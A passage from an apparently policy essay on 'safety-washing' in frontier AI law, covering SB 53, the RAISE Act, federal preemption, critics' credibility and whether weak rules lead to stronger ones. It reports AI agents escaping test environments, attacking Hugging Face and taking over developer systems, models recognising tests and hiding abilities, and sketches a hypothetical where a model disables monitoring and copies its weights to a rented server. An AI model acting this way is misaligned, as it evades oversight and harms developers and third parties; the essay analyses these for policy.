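A weaker safeguard can displace a stronger rule by helping a company avoid it. For example, a company may use federated learning, which trains a model on data that never leave users' phones, and then argue that privacy rules about collecting data do not apply to it. The method may give users some real privacy while also putting the company's activities outside a law that would have given them more. Yew and Judge make similar points about encryption and synthetic data.

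Companies can also change what regulators aim at. They develop evaluations and alignment methods, offer them as the solution to AI risk, and so draw officials towards voluntary standards that industry controls. This argument fits some events in 2026 quite well. When OpenAI published its own framework for federal regulation in June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified preemption of state law "far more fully" than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessors on which everything else depended. A legislature that adopted such a framework as written would override state law immediately, before the safety system had been built and with no guarantee that it would be.

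This account explains how safety work can serve a company's interest in weaker law. It cannot show that any particular technique was useless, or that the company would have accepted stricter regulation without that technique. An evaluation that reveals a dangerous ability is worth having even if the developer's lobbyists mention it in testimony. A legislator can ask whether the technique is being offered in addition to existing law or as a reason to remove some of it.

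Supporters of a single national rule reply that uniformity can improve safety. *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal from Hyperdimensional, would have paused certain state AI laws for three years and required frontier developers to disclose how they evaluate and limit risks, while leaving victims free to sue under the common law. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, says that state laws can contradict each other. Some require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. CCIA's economist estimates that federal preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, though the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

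These costs come mainly from laws that don't address catastrophic risk. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by CCIA's count, and only a few of the laws now in force concern frontier safety. Those few are fairly similar, and they apply to companies that can easily afford lawyers. Overriding SB 53 would not help a small business that is worried about fifty state definitions of an AI product.

The better argument for a national rule is that only a national government can bind every American developer, wherever it operates. It can also hire specialists and use classified intelligence that a state emergency office will never see. Even Fiefia, who fought preemption in Utah and in Washington, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. FRONTIER's reporting and rulemaking provisions show that a national rule can be both clearer and stronger than the state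 laws it replaces. But none of this requires barring states from setting stronger rules. At the same debate in December, Butler proposed that Congress find the strongest protections states have enacted, match them, and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts as they ordinarily do. If the federal standard were as strong as its promoters say, few states would have much reason to add to it.

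## Who can credibly make the charge

When a promoter calls a federal bill strong, a critic often calls it safety-washing. Legislators rarely have time to work through the text and the test reports themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the critic.

A charge of safety-washing is most credible when the critic meets four conditions. First, they have access to the facts, such as test records. Second, they have the technical knowledge to judge whether a safeguard would stop a model and the legal knowledge to judge what a clause requires. Third, they can speak without losing a job, a contract or access to a model. Fourth, they have no money, votes or reputation at stake in the answer.

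Hardly anyone meets all four. The developer holds the records that show how well a safeguard works, and people usually see them by working for the developer or signing an agreement with it. Both tend to come with confidentiality duties, and often with pay. Someone who leaves can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date.

| Critic | Access to the facts | Competence | Freedom to speak | Stake |
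|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current employees | Good within their own team | Technical, rarely legal | Limited by contracts and fear for the job | Salary and shares |
| Former employees | Good at first, then out of date | Technical, rarely legal | Better, though confidentiality duties remain | Any shares they kept |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer grants | Technical | Limited by access terms | Future access and contracts |
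| Watchdogs | Published documents | Varies | Good | Donations and attention |
| Legal scholars and advocates | Laws, bills and published documents | Legal | Good | A cause, or a bill they helped to write |
| State officials | Can demand records | Legal, often thin on the technical side | Limited during investigations | Votes, and tax revenue from the industry |
| Journalists | Leaks, interviews and published documents | Varies | Good | Readers, and sources they want to keep |

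How much access a critic needs depends on the accusation. Anyone with the text of SB 53 could have noticed that a developer doesn't have to report most escapes that hurt nobody. To show that a company's safety framework changed nothing, a critic would have to know what the staff did before and after they wrote it.

### Insiders

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training models, mostly at OpenAI. In a post on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

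Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it hard to accuse him of speaking for profit. He still held shares in OpenAI, though he criticised that company too. OpenAI might gain if customers left Anthropic, or lose if his warning led to strict rules for everyone.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they were. Both have reasons to protect their employer's reputation, so their agreement gives his account some weight. A sceptic could reply that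 talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt, and Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but that he expected the race to make companies cut corners. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what researchers believe, but weak evidence that any particular safeguard is a sham. He also said that models' ability to recognise tests was now "just a daily fact" of working with them, which matters for any law that relies on test results. In a column for Fortune, Emily Forlini (2026) complained that he had not said what anyone should do. A witness does not have to propose a remedy, but legislators cannot tell from a general warning which clause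 to check.

SB 53 makes it safer for some insiders to speak up. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. According to the National Law Review, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask for an injunction before trial. The developer must also tell covered employees about these rights, through a notice at work or in writing every year.

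The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on speeding up training and finds logs of an agent leaving its test environment may not qualify. Coxon might not have qualified either. The act protects reports to officials and managers but not posts on X, and it does nothing for someone who resigns and forfeits shares.

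When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, his office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state evidently expects to need insiders, so it has good reason to protect all of a developer's employees and contractors. Officials would then have to sort through more complaints from people who had misunderstood what they saw, but the protection seems worth the extra work.

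Outside evaluators see unreleased models too, but they depend on developers for access, as Rif Saurous of METR told California senators. An evaluator's lack of published criticism of a developer is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An evaluator's report deserves more trust if it states who could edit it and what the evaluator asked to see but did not get.

### The Midas Project's allegations

A watchdog doesn't need inside access if it compares a company's public actions with its public promises. The Midas Project, a non-profit founded by Tyler Johnston, did this twice in 2026, both times accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework.

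In February the accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving their developer or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that its tests had found none (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company conceded that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and that the framework's wording was ambiguous, though Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity.

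An outsider can't settle this dispute, because the wording is contested and OpenAI itself could measure the relevant ability only indirectly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) described the model as able to take on "long-running tasks", which seems to support the Midas Project's case. But it also said that users could steer the model while it worked, and working under supervision is different from working alone. Fortune (2026) reported that critics raised the matter again in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents in that attack ran on later models, so the attack is poor evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

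The September accusation is much easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. It committed to assessing every new model for four dangers and assigning one of three risk tiers for each: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations.

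OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. This reply does not cover loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that danger. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them. The Midas Project appears to have the better argument on that question, since SB 53 requires transparency reports to summarise the results of safety assessments.

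Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and it does not appear to have since announced a finding on either accusation. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit is not a ruling in the Midas Project's favour. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but the allegation is about how OpenAI contained and monitored its tests, and the title page cites unfair competition and nuisance law.

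The Midas Project has a stake in finding violations, since a watchdog that finds none will struggle to attract attention or donors. That stake hardly mattered in September, because any reader could open the three model reports and look for the tiers.

### Advocates, officials and reporters

Lawyers and advocates can also build a case from what companies have published. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

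Companies have little reason to invent such statements, so a reader can take them seriously without trusting the groups that collected them. The warning to investors is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers who draft these documents list remote dangers to protect the company from lawsuits. The groups also claim that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, but this is their own inference. Hubinger's remark about superintelligence gives it some support, though he was not talking about every safeguard Anthropic uses today.

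The complaint relies on the New York Times, the BBC, ABC News and Reuters for its account of escaped agents. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states cited similar coverage, from Reuters and Tom's Hardware, in an August letter to OpenAI. Much of this coverage is based on what OpenAI chose to disclose. A legislator who hears the same story from an advocate, an official and a reporter may therefore have only one source for it, OpenAI.

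State officials can go further than other outsiders because they can demand records. Bonta served his subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But officials also need staff who know what to ask for, and early in 2026 Bonta's office was still building its expertise through a new AI programme, as Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reported in Romanian. Even the developer may not have the facts. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

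Elected officials have mixed interests. Suing an unpopular company may win votes. But California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reported that this money had helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Bonta's lawsuit is somewhat more credible because he sued a company whose success helps fund the state's budget. California's officials also have a reason to defend California's law. The New York State Comptroller's audit of New York City's hiring-tool law avoided that problem because the auditors had legal access to the records and did not enforce the law themselves.

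Journalists bring accusations to a wide audience and usually ask the accused to reply, but the first version of a story can mislead. On the day it published Nolan's story about GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher in the story. It disclosed both changes in a note, but some readers will have seen only the original. Small errors also go uncorrected. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 to 2024, before the bill existed, and probably confuses it with SB 1047.

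### When a company criticises the law

Developers often know better than anyone whether a safety rule would work, and they have the largest stake in the answer. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules once they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that national bodies could carry out tests that a state could not, some of them involving sensitive information. PYMNTS quoted the company complaining about holding back innovation "without improving safety", which comes close to accusing the state of safety-washing.

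Lehane had a point about California's limited capacity, as the slow start of its incident-reporting system later showed. But read literally, his proposal would have counted a signature as compliance a year before the European Commission could enforce its rules on these models.

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its position and asked California to amend SB 53. The changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

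This reversal is credible evidence that SB 53 had a gap, because OpenAI drew attention to its own failure by saying so. The gap was also visible in the statute, so readers can check it without relying on OpenAI. The reversal does not prove that OpenAI's earlier objections were insincere, because its own agents had just produced new evidence.

The change may also benefit OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura runs AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that costly monitoring could create a "moat" around established developers, but that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had already spent heavily on new safeguards, so a law requiring them would make its rivals spend similar amounts. How much this would protect established developers depends on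 who has to comply. An amendment with the same revenue threshold as SB 53's heavier duties would apply to Google and Anthropic but exempt most start-ups.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, outsiders can examine the wording it proposed. The version Engadget quoted defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outside party's security and expose its confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face. It does not obviously cover agents that take over the developer's own systems, which Bonta alleges has happened at OpenAI, though OpenAI's separate request for stronger cybersecurity might cover them. The quoted sentence also requires monitoring but doesn't name anyone outside the company who would receive the results.

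In September OpenAI backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. If those two were SB 813 and AB 1405, backing them committed OpenAI to little, because both leave audits voluntary. OpenAI will face a harder choice if legislators propose amending SB 53 to add a reporting deadline and a large fine.

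### How people misuse the charge

Anyone who opposes all regulation can say that each new bill will not make people safer. Newsom may have been sincere when he warned that SB 1047 would give people a false sense of security, but the warning helped justify a veto that left California without a frontier AI law for another year.

Developers can use the charge against rivals, but rivalry is a poor explanation of Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield that OpenAI backed. Although the two companies compete fiercely, the shield would have protected Anthropic as well.

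An advocacy group that campaigns for prohibition has a reason to call every compromise a fraud, because some of the group's supporters might decide a ban was unnecessary if a modest law worked. The ControlAI adviser who wants funders to abandon evaluators may be in this position. Advocates who helped to pass a modest law are tempted to overrate it. Encode was one of the sponsors of SB 53, according to the California State Assembly, so Calvin has a reason to think the law worth protecting when he attacks Anthropic's federal draft for displacing state rules.

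A legislator can ask any of these critics which amendment would make them withdraw the charge. If a critic can name one, they are probably objecting to the rule itself. Otherwise, they may oppose regulation in general or believe that only a ban would work. Either position deserves a hearing, but the critic should state it openly instead of presenting it as a flaw in the drafting.

### Why a stake is a reason to check

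Disqualifying everyone with an interest would leave almost nobody to make the charge. Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies, and evaluators and state agencies recruit from the same small group. Critics of the industry have professional interests too. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey whose firm represents the four advocacy groups, now practises privately, where a prominent lawsuit can bring in clients.

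A critic's interests matter most when listeners have to rely on the critic's word. Only Coxon can say what he saw at Anthropic, so it is relevant that he gave up shares there and kept shares in OpenAI. Interests matter less when the critic points to a document anyone can read.

A rough calculation shows how little a bare accusation can be worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all proposed safety rules are empty. One critic attacks 90% of the empty rules and 80% of the sound ones. When this critic attacks a rule, the chance that it is empty rises from 50% to only 53%:

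*0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53*

A more selective critic attacks 60% of the empty rules and 10% of the sound ones. An attack from this critic raises the chance to 86%:

*0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86*

These figures apply only to the accusation itself, before anyone examines the reasons for it. A clause that exempts every existing developer is just as damaging if the indiscriminate critic finds it as if a neutral professor does. Interested critics may even be the most likely to find it, because they have the most reason to read a 269-page bill to the end. They also have a reason to omit any clause that weakens their case, so a legislator should ask the bill's supporters what the critics left out.

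### An accusation that an outsider can check

Readers need to take less on trust when a critic's accusation includes four things. The critic should quote and date the promoter's claim, so that readers can see that someone made the promise. The critic should then cite the clause that is supposed to fulfil the promise and explain, step by step, how harm could still occur despite it. Finally, the critic should say what evidence would refute the accusation. People should be able to obtain that evidence within a reasonable time, but a year without a catastrophe would not refute the accusation.

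The Midas Project's September accusation has most of these parts. It cites OpenAI's promise to assign risk tiers and the duty in SB 53 to keep such promises, and OpenAI could answer much of it by publishing the tiers. But it doesn't explain how the alleged failure would lead to harm. Leaving a tier unpublished doesn't make a model more dangerous, although OpenAI might have missed a warning sign if it never did the loss-of-control assessment. The accusation is therefore a good one about compliance, but it doesn't show that the public was less safe.

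OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53 could face a full accusation of this kind. An accuser could cite the claim, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez from August 2026, that the company's support for the law helps to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", and compare it with the proposed definition of a serious incident. The route to harm could begin when a model under test disables its developer's monitoring, copies its own weights to a server it has rented with the developer's money, and keeps working there unsupervised. Under the proposed definition, this would not be a serious incident because the model has not broken into any third party's systems.

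The accusation would fail if the amendment's cybersecurity provisions required developers to detect and report such a copy, or if test records showed that monitoring for attacks on outsiders also reliably caught this behaviour. A fair critic can only make the accusation conditionally until a California legislator publishes the text of such an amendment.

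## When a weak rule is worth supporting

A critic who has shown that a rule does little still has to decide whether to oppose it. The rule may be the best one available, or it may keep a better one from passing. So people who agree about what a bill says, and even about how dangerous AI is, can disagree about how to vote.

### Salib's case for taking the bill on offer

In June 2025 New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it. Several writers opposed the bill even though they agreed that governments should regulate such risks. Salib (2025), a law professor who is himself sceptical of most AI regulation, argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* that these writers were making a systematic error.

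Salib started by observing that every law is imperfect. Kevin Frazier had complained that RAISE's penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the Attorney General would lack resources and use them badly, that words like "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous, and that there might be too few auditors. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had said much the same about California's SB 1047. Salib did not think these complaints were exactly wrong. But they are poor reasons to reject a particular law, because they would justify rejecting every law. All laws contain some vague words, all regulators are short of staff, and any fixed fine hurts a start-up more than a large company.

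He also expected worse law or none if RAISE failed. He thought the average AI bill was horrible, so a typical bill from Congress would probably be worse than RAISE, and the Trump administration openly opposed safety regulation. Anyone waiting for a well-drafted federal law might therefore wait four years or longer, while the technology changed radically.

Events have mostly supported the forecast. A year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California enacted a law without that bill's ban on unreasonably risky models. Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. Salib also predicted that states would find it easier to copy one another than to write incompatible rules, and the California and New York laws did end up similar.

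Salib's opponents thought the bills were too burdensome, and his replies to them work less well against the charge of safety-washing, which is that a rule is empty. He defended vague wording by arguing that a broad standard suits a field in which nobody yet knows the best precautions. That is a good defence of RAISE as it then stood, because the Attorney General could have sued a developer whose safeguards were unreasonable. It does not support a law under which the vague words are in the developer's own framework and no official can challenge them. Salib also praised RAISE for prescribing no particular safeguard, barring private lawsuits and capping penalties at a level companies could survive, but someone who suspected the law was empty could cite the same features against it.

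The sponsor of a worthless bill can also say that "no law is perfect," so that argument can't justify supporting a bill by itself. Salib used it, but he also went through RAISE's provisions and concluded that it was a pretty good bill. A supporter of any other bill has to review its provisions too before drawing the same conclusion about it.

The argument for supporting a weak rule fails when the bill takes away existing protections. Rejecting SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield, left injured people with the right to sue they already had, and rejecting a federal ceiling leaves state laws in force. The choice in such cases is between the bill's protections and the ones already in place. Salib recognised this and opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was then considering. He wrote that there was no patchwork of state safety laws to fix, because none existed, and that Congress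 could still override bad state laws if they appeared.

He also has to make a new forecast for each bill, because the alternative changes. It was probably nothing for RAISE in June 2025, but for a weak California bill in December 2026 it may be most of what the governor's expert panel recommended.

### Weak rules as groundwork

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but he also supports weak rules. He expects them to do little directly about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, though required testing has a small chance of catching a disaster in time. He thinks their main value is that they prepare for stronger rules.

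Weak rules could lead to stronger ones in several ways. A government has to know who is capable of dangerous training before it can stop it, so it must first monitor developers or computer chips. Published test results and protections for whistleblowers make it more likely that people hear about alarming behaviour before it kills anyone. Politicians who have passed one AI law may also be more willing to consider another. Dickens was least sure of this last route. He could think of some weak laws that were followed by strong ones and others that were not. Even where a strong law did follow, a general change in attitudes might have produced both.

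He thought whistleblower protection would help a little and had no downside. He considered required safety frameworks a minor gain because most frontier developers already published them, and he thought the requirement might even lead companies to write weak ones to avoid binding themselves. He could not see what advance notice of large training runs would achieve unless a government also restricted the runs. He ranked incident reporting below testing for dangerous abilities because incidents might not happen, might go undetected, or might come too late.

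He listed lost effort and regulation fatigue as downsides of supporting a weak rule. Campaigning for one takes time away from campaigning for a strong rule, although an organisation can endorse a bill in an afternoon, and SB 53 and RAISE were not competing with stronger bills when he wrote. Fatigue sets in when legislators think they already have rules and see no need for more. He also counted the benefits people would lose if regulation slowed AI down, but he thought the reduction in risk easily justified that loss.

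The events of 2026 partly fit his account. The attack on Hugging Face pushed politicians towards stronger rules, as he expected a frightening incident to do. But the state thought SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, so the weak law deserves little credit for the warning. It was more useful afterwards. Drafting took Newsom's panel less time than starting from scratch would have, because there was already a statute to widen, a set of definitions to correct, and an office that received reports.

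A former policy trainee at the European Parliament was more critical of such reasoning. In a comment on Adam Scholl's 2022 post about safetywashing, the trainee described leaving a well-paid job to do something that looked like a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained explanation of how it would make AI safe. The trainee was horrified that most people they spoke to in AI policy seemed to be doing the same. These people justified their work by its indirect benefits, saying that it built up the field, created better norms and put them in a position of influence. The trainee accepted that such benefits were real and important, but advised great scepticism about any measure whose direct effects were unpromising.

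Another commenter replied that indirect effects are often very large, citing a billionaire who had come to fund AI safety research by starting a cryptocurrency exchange. The description fits Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost his exchange and his fortune within months of the comment. Indirect effects can be large, as the commenter said, but the example also shows how badly people forecast them.

A legislator can apply the trainee's warning by asking what a weak rule would leave behind. An office with technical staff, a register of developers or a right to demand records will still exist when someone proposes a stronger law. Momentum may be gone by then, and the promoter of an empty rule can claim it as easily as the promoter of a useful one.

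### The case for prohibition alone

Some campaigners think no rule is adequate if it lets companies keep building more capable models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote that view into the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

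Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, responded on 30 November to Dario Amodei's outline for legislation. They argued that regulating models case by case is doomed because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model might later pose. They warned that the outline could produce "a sort of safety-washing", in which companies continue to act dangerously with "a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reported. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, objected that nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

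If regulators cannot judge models one at a time, a law that relies on testing them will allow some that it should stop. Part of the Sanders and Casar bill has the same problem, because its new department would review models case by case once the pause ended. The permanent ban avoids this problem only if officials can recognise a superintelligence in time.

The sponsors have described superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to any system that matches human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that models already on sale meet that description. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds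 humans across most domains or has the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. A company could argue for years that its model did not meet this second description, and a ban that never applied to anything would be safety-washing. The sponsors partly guard against this by also banning "precursor" abilities, which Roll Call lists as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Since current models can do some of these things to some degree, that clause might have more immediate effect than the ban on superintelligence.

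The bill has supporters inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). According to the same report, the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the House from January, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the government to seek such an agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for confronting the problem but wanted "a more measured approach".

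Believing that only a ban is adequate doesn't settle how to vote on a weaker bill. Dickens wants a ban and was glad to see SB 53 pass. In the invented example used earlier, where the stronger law would cut risk by 20%, lowering the chance of that law by 4 percentage points cancelled the weak rule's benefit. For someone who thinks the stronger law would be a ban that cut risk by 80%, a drop of just one point cancels it. This explains much of prohibitionists' hostility to modest bills without assuming bad motives. By the same arithmetic, a weak rule that raised the chance of a ban by one point would be worth twice its direct effect. Prohibitionists therefore have especially strong reason to find out whether weak rules make a ban more or less likely.

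### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Psychologists have studied a version of this question since the 1960s. In the best-known early experiment on what salespeople call getting a foot in the door, researchers asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their lawns. About 17% agreed, compared with 76% of householders who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving.

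Few later experiments found anything so dramatic. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled 15 years of these experiments and found a weak effect overall, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. A year later *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* reported a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even in the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, that correlation would mean roughly 58% of those who had first received the small request agreed, compared with 42% of the rest. The technique worked only for requests that served some social good, which a safety law does, and a longer delay between the requests did not weaken it.

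Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributed the mixed results to several psychological processes that the small request can set off. People who agree to it may come to see themselves as supporters of the cause and want to act consistently. They may also resent the pressure, which makes them less likely to agree again. Something similar could happen to a state senator who has voted for one AI bill and is then asked by its sponsors to support another. But these experiments are weak evidence about legislatures, because a senator also has to deal with lobbyists, party leaders and a budget, which don't affect a householder deciding about a lawn sign.

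Advocates of a ban sometimes hope for the reverse effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. The 1984 analysis found a correlation of 0.15 for this technique, and only when the second request came soon after the first. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) pooled 35 years of studies and found that the technique had a correlation of 0.126 with what people said they would do, but only 0.052, not statistically significant, with what they did. Months usually pass between one bill and the next, so asking for a ban is unlikely to achieve much as a tactic, though campaigners may have other good reasons to ask for one.

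David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested regulation fatigue more directly in six experiments, published in 2019. They told people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge" rule that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined themselves as policymakers. Some could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments everyone decided on both policies, and the researchers varied which came first.

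| Experiment | Support for the tax when people decided on it alone or first | Support when the nudge was also on offer or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| A repeat with 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as more painful, 399 people | 46% | 38% |
| Painful tax again, 402 people | 45% | 26% |
| Painful tax with an unrelated nudge about pensions, 400 people | 44% | 44% |
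| Varied order, 409 people recruited online | 61% | 43% |
| Varied order, 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The 63% and 38% results could be due to chance. Across all the climate experiments, though, the nudge lowered support for the tax by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but fairly consistent effect. The pension nudge made no difference, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have felt the easier measure had dealt with the problem. Even participants who knew the tax was more effective supported it less when the nudge was available.

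In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people decided on it first and 60% when they decided on the nudge first. Other participants also decided on the nudge first, but the researchers told them that it would make only a small difference to total emissions. In this group, 72% supported the tax and 79% supported the nudge. Support for the nudge was 82% among those who had not been told this, a difference too small to mean much. Telling people how little the nudge would do prevented the drop in support for the tax without meaningfully reducing support for the nudge.

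Several things limit how far this applies to AI. The decisions were hypothetical, and participants made them within minutes. A carbon tax also raises household bills, which gives people a reason to welcome a painless substitute, whereas most of the direct cost of frontier AI rules falls on a few rich companies. Voters should therefore show less fatigue over AI rules. Legislators may not, because those companies employ lobbyists to suggest to them that the existing law is enough.

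Voluntary promises can have the same effect as a weak rule. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, government officials, and environmental activists reached with the help of the conservation group Audubon. They told participants about modest steps that companies were voluntarily taking to protect the environment. All three groups, even the activists and officials, became less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined the voluntary effort.

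This evidence suggests that the White House Accord, which six leading companies backed, should have reduced demand for legislation more than a promise by Anthropic alone would have. If it has not, continuing reports of escaped agents may be the reason. An experiment that tells people about a voluntary programme and then asks their opinion cannot measure how later incidents would change that opinion.

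### How American drug law grew stronger

In United States drug regulation, a weak law came before stronger ones. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made manufacturers disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol and opium, and forbade false labels. No official reviewed a medicine before it went on sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not prohibit false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended it the next year to cover such claims, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

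The 1906 act also gave false assurance. Manufacturers could print on a label that they guaranteed the product under the act, and many buyers thought this meant the government had approved it. The Department of Agriculture eventually abolished the wording.

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a new antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent that it had not tested for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal inspectors tracked down most of the remaining stock, but their legal ground for seizing it was that the name "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. A stronger bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed in 1938 and required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though they could go ahead if officials did not object in time.

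The 1938 drug law was strong enough for Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, to keep thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, along with the agency's explicit approval.

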